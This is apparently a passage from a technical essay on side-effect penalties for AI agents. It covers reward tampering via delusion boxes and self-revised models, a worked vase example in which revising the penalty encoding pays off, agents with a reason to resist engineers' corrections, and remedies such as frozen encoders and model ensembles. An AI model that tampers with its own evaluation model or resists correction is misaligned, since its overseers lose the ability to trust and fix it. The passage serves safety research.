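The concern is older than impact measures. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", a device that alters an agent's observations before they reach it. An agent rewarded for what it observes can maximize its reward by using the box. Bill Hibbard proposed rewarding the agent for what it infers about the world instead of its raw observations. But this makes the agent's model part of the reward process, so it matters whether the agent has a reason to change the model.

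*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark the agent's decisions and rewards. The agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a chain does not guarantee that the incentive exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing can depend on another.

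In the vase example, the robot's best plan depends on which encoding determines the penalty. Suppose the robot can reduce k from 1 to 0.1 before it moves, which lowers its score by 0.5. If the revised encoding determines the penalty, revising it and going through the vase scores 10 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 9, which is more than the detour scores. If the encoding in force when the robot makes its plan determines the penalty, the same plan scores 10 − 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, and the detour scores higher.

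Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent that judge the future by their current model. One kind expects a later model to guide its later decisions, so it may have a reason to preserve the current model and keep those decisions serving its present objective. This discourages self-serving revisions, but could also give the agent a reason to resist corrections by engineers. The other kind plans as if the current model would guide all its later actions. Everitt and colleagues show that this kind can be designed to have no reason to influence future models. For this result, they assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

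Even an honest revision of a model can change what a fixed reward function rewards. In one example, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from one model to the other, a reward function that uses the first number would encourage the opposite behaviour.

These results describe what would benefit a sufficiently capable agent. They don't show that any trained agent has revised its model for this reason. Everitt and colleagues wrote that the reinforcement-learning agents of the time mostly weren't capable of serious tampering.

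### Learning which parts of the world the agent controls

Some methods try to learn the boundary between what an agent controls and what happens anyway. An inverse model predicts the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Ivashkov and colleagues required their encoder to preserve enough information for this prediction, which kept it from collapsing to the same code for every image.

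The resulting codes represented what the agent controlled. When the agent moved one dot and another moved at random, the code represented only the first. In another test, a triangle moved and turned. When the recorded actions included its movements but not its turns, images rebuilt from the code showed a blur in the right place. When the actions included both, the images showed a sharp triangle. What the code represents therefore depends partly on which actions the designers list.

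An inverse model needs only enough evidence to identify the action, which is a problem for measuring side effects. If the robot's movement already reveals what it did, the encoder can leave the broken vase out of the representation. In the block-pushing task, a linear probe recovered the agent's position from the code with an R² of 0.99, but the block's orientation with only 0.66. With a different method of preventing collapse, the R² for orientation was 0.93. Ivashkov and colleagues call the loss of information irrelevant to the training actions "a feature rather than a bug", but an impact measure may well need that information.

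Delayed effects are easy to lose in this way. When an agent schedules a deletion for midnight, the new entry in the schedule is enough to identify the action from the next observation. The files are still there, and training a one-step inverse model doesn't require the encoder to represent them. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, instead predict the first action from the current observation and one several steps later. If the schedule is empty again after midnight, the missing files may be the only evidence of what the agent did, so the encoder has to represent them.

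Lamb and colleagues also limit how much the code can hold, which makes it discard whatever the agent neither controls nor needs for control. They prove that their method finds exactly the controllable part of the world under strict assumptions. There must be finitely many controllable states, the agent's actions must change them without randomness, and the uncontrolled part must never interact with them. In tests with a robot arm, a maze and a simulated house, the learned states nearly matched the true ones. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) later showed that the method may have to look much further ahead than claimed. If the controllable states change periodically, looking further ahead is never enough, so the paper adds a term that requires each code to predict the next.

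If an agent sees the server only in the evening and the next morning, and the scheduled job also deletes the files every night, the files are always gone by morning. Their absence doesn't show whether the agent issued its delete command, so an inverse model doesn't need to represent it. The but-for test also fails, because the files would be gone even without the agent's command. The job also violates the assumption that uncontrolled processes never interact with what the agent controls.

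A learned boundary can also include too much. Ivashkov and colleagues warn that habits in the training data can link actions to things the agent doesn't control. If a robot always closes the curtains at dusk, the fading light helps predict its action, and the encoder may represent the light as if the robot had dimmed it.

The boundary is even harder to find in recordings that don't include the agent's actions. Latent action models infer the actions from changes between video frames, and *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they capture the agent's effects or irrelevant noise. According to *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026), that analysis shows that the noise can take priority when it varies more. If a storm moves a whole fence while a robot makes a small change to a vase, the model could therefore capture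 the fence's movement instead of the robot's effect. Labelling the actions in a small part of the data has helped in practice.

*DWM* (2026) adds a component to a world model for changes that would occur even if the agent did nothing, such as an object sliding under gravity. This separates them from the changes the agent causes. Without this separation, *DWM* argues, the model can mix the two kinds of change and make either hard to attribute. The approach works better when the two kinds of change add together than when the agent's action alters what a background process does later, as with a scheduled deletion.

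Even with a good boundary, one must still choose how far ahead to look. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that leaves the front door open on its way to the shops, and the wind then knocks over a vase. Comparing states just after the door opens would miss the damage. Comparing forecasts of what follows from opening the door and from doing nothing would catch it, provided the forecasts extend far enough. But the agent then incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, even if it closes the door behind it and the vase doesn't break.

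### Remedies and their costs

No single remedy covers all three routes.

| Remedy | Accident | Selection | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| vary the actions in training | helps | no direct help | no direct help |
| train the encoding on prediction alone | no help by itself | removes the penalty's direct influence | no help if the agent can still revise the encoding |
| freeze the encoding | preserves earlier omissions | prevents further shrinking | helps if the agent cannot change it |
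| judge with a model the agent does not influence | helps only if that model has better data | helps | helps |
| require several models to agree | helps if their data differ | helps if the penalty does not train all of them | helps if the agent cannot influence all of them |

A robot that varies its actions at random near vases will break some. Varying the actions in a simulator reduces the damage, but this works only for objects that somebody has put in the simulator.

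An encoding trained only on prediction needs some safeguard against collapse, and it may also leave out damage that never becomes visible. Everitt and colleagues note that training a model to predict observations favours representing something only if a possible future observation would reveal it. The encoding might therefore omit a vase broken behind a door that nobody opens again. The reward also still influences the encoding indirectly, because it shapes the agent's behaviour, which supplies the training data. For example, a robot that always takes the detour gives its encoder few examples of broken vases.

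A frozen encoder can't represent anything new, and even a perfect encoding doesn't guarantee a good baseline. Nam and colleagues gave some of their predictors the true state of the world instead of images. The prediction errors still grew when a new goal required unfamiliar contact with objects, often by a factor of ten to a thousand. They grew far less when the agent only had to move through free space. Since breaking a vase involves contact, a frozen encoder could represent the vase correctly while the predictor misjudges what would have happened to it.

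If the agent uses the current model to evaluate all future events, the model's mistakes affect every plan until the next update. Everitt and colleagues describe another approach for learned reward functions, which is to use the function that would have been learned if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy instead. The same could be done with an encoder, but it would take a lot of computation and could discard real discoveries. If an agent following the safe policy would never enter the room with the vase, the resulting encoder may not represent vases.

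Requiring several models to agree resembles the rules that count an event as a cause in some or in all apt models. If one encoder has the vase's feature at full scale and three have it at a tenth, their penalties for the broken vase are 5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 1.625, so going through the vase earns 8.375 and still beats the detour. If an action must instead have a low penalty under all four, the largest penalty counts, and the robot takes the detour. But a false alarm from one model can then block a harmless action, and each added model makes false alarms more likely.

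Models trained on the same recordings may also omit the same effects. Nam and colleagues point out that predictors can give the same outputs on all the training data and still differ on new combinations of states and actions. Disagreement about what would have happened without the agent's action is therefore a useful warning that the data don't determine the answer. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they do, especially if every model was trained on recordings of a robot that always drove through the vase.
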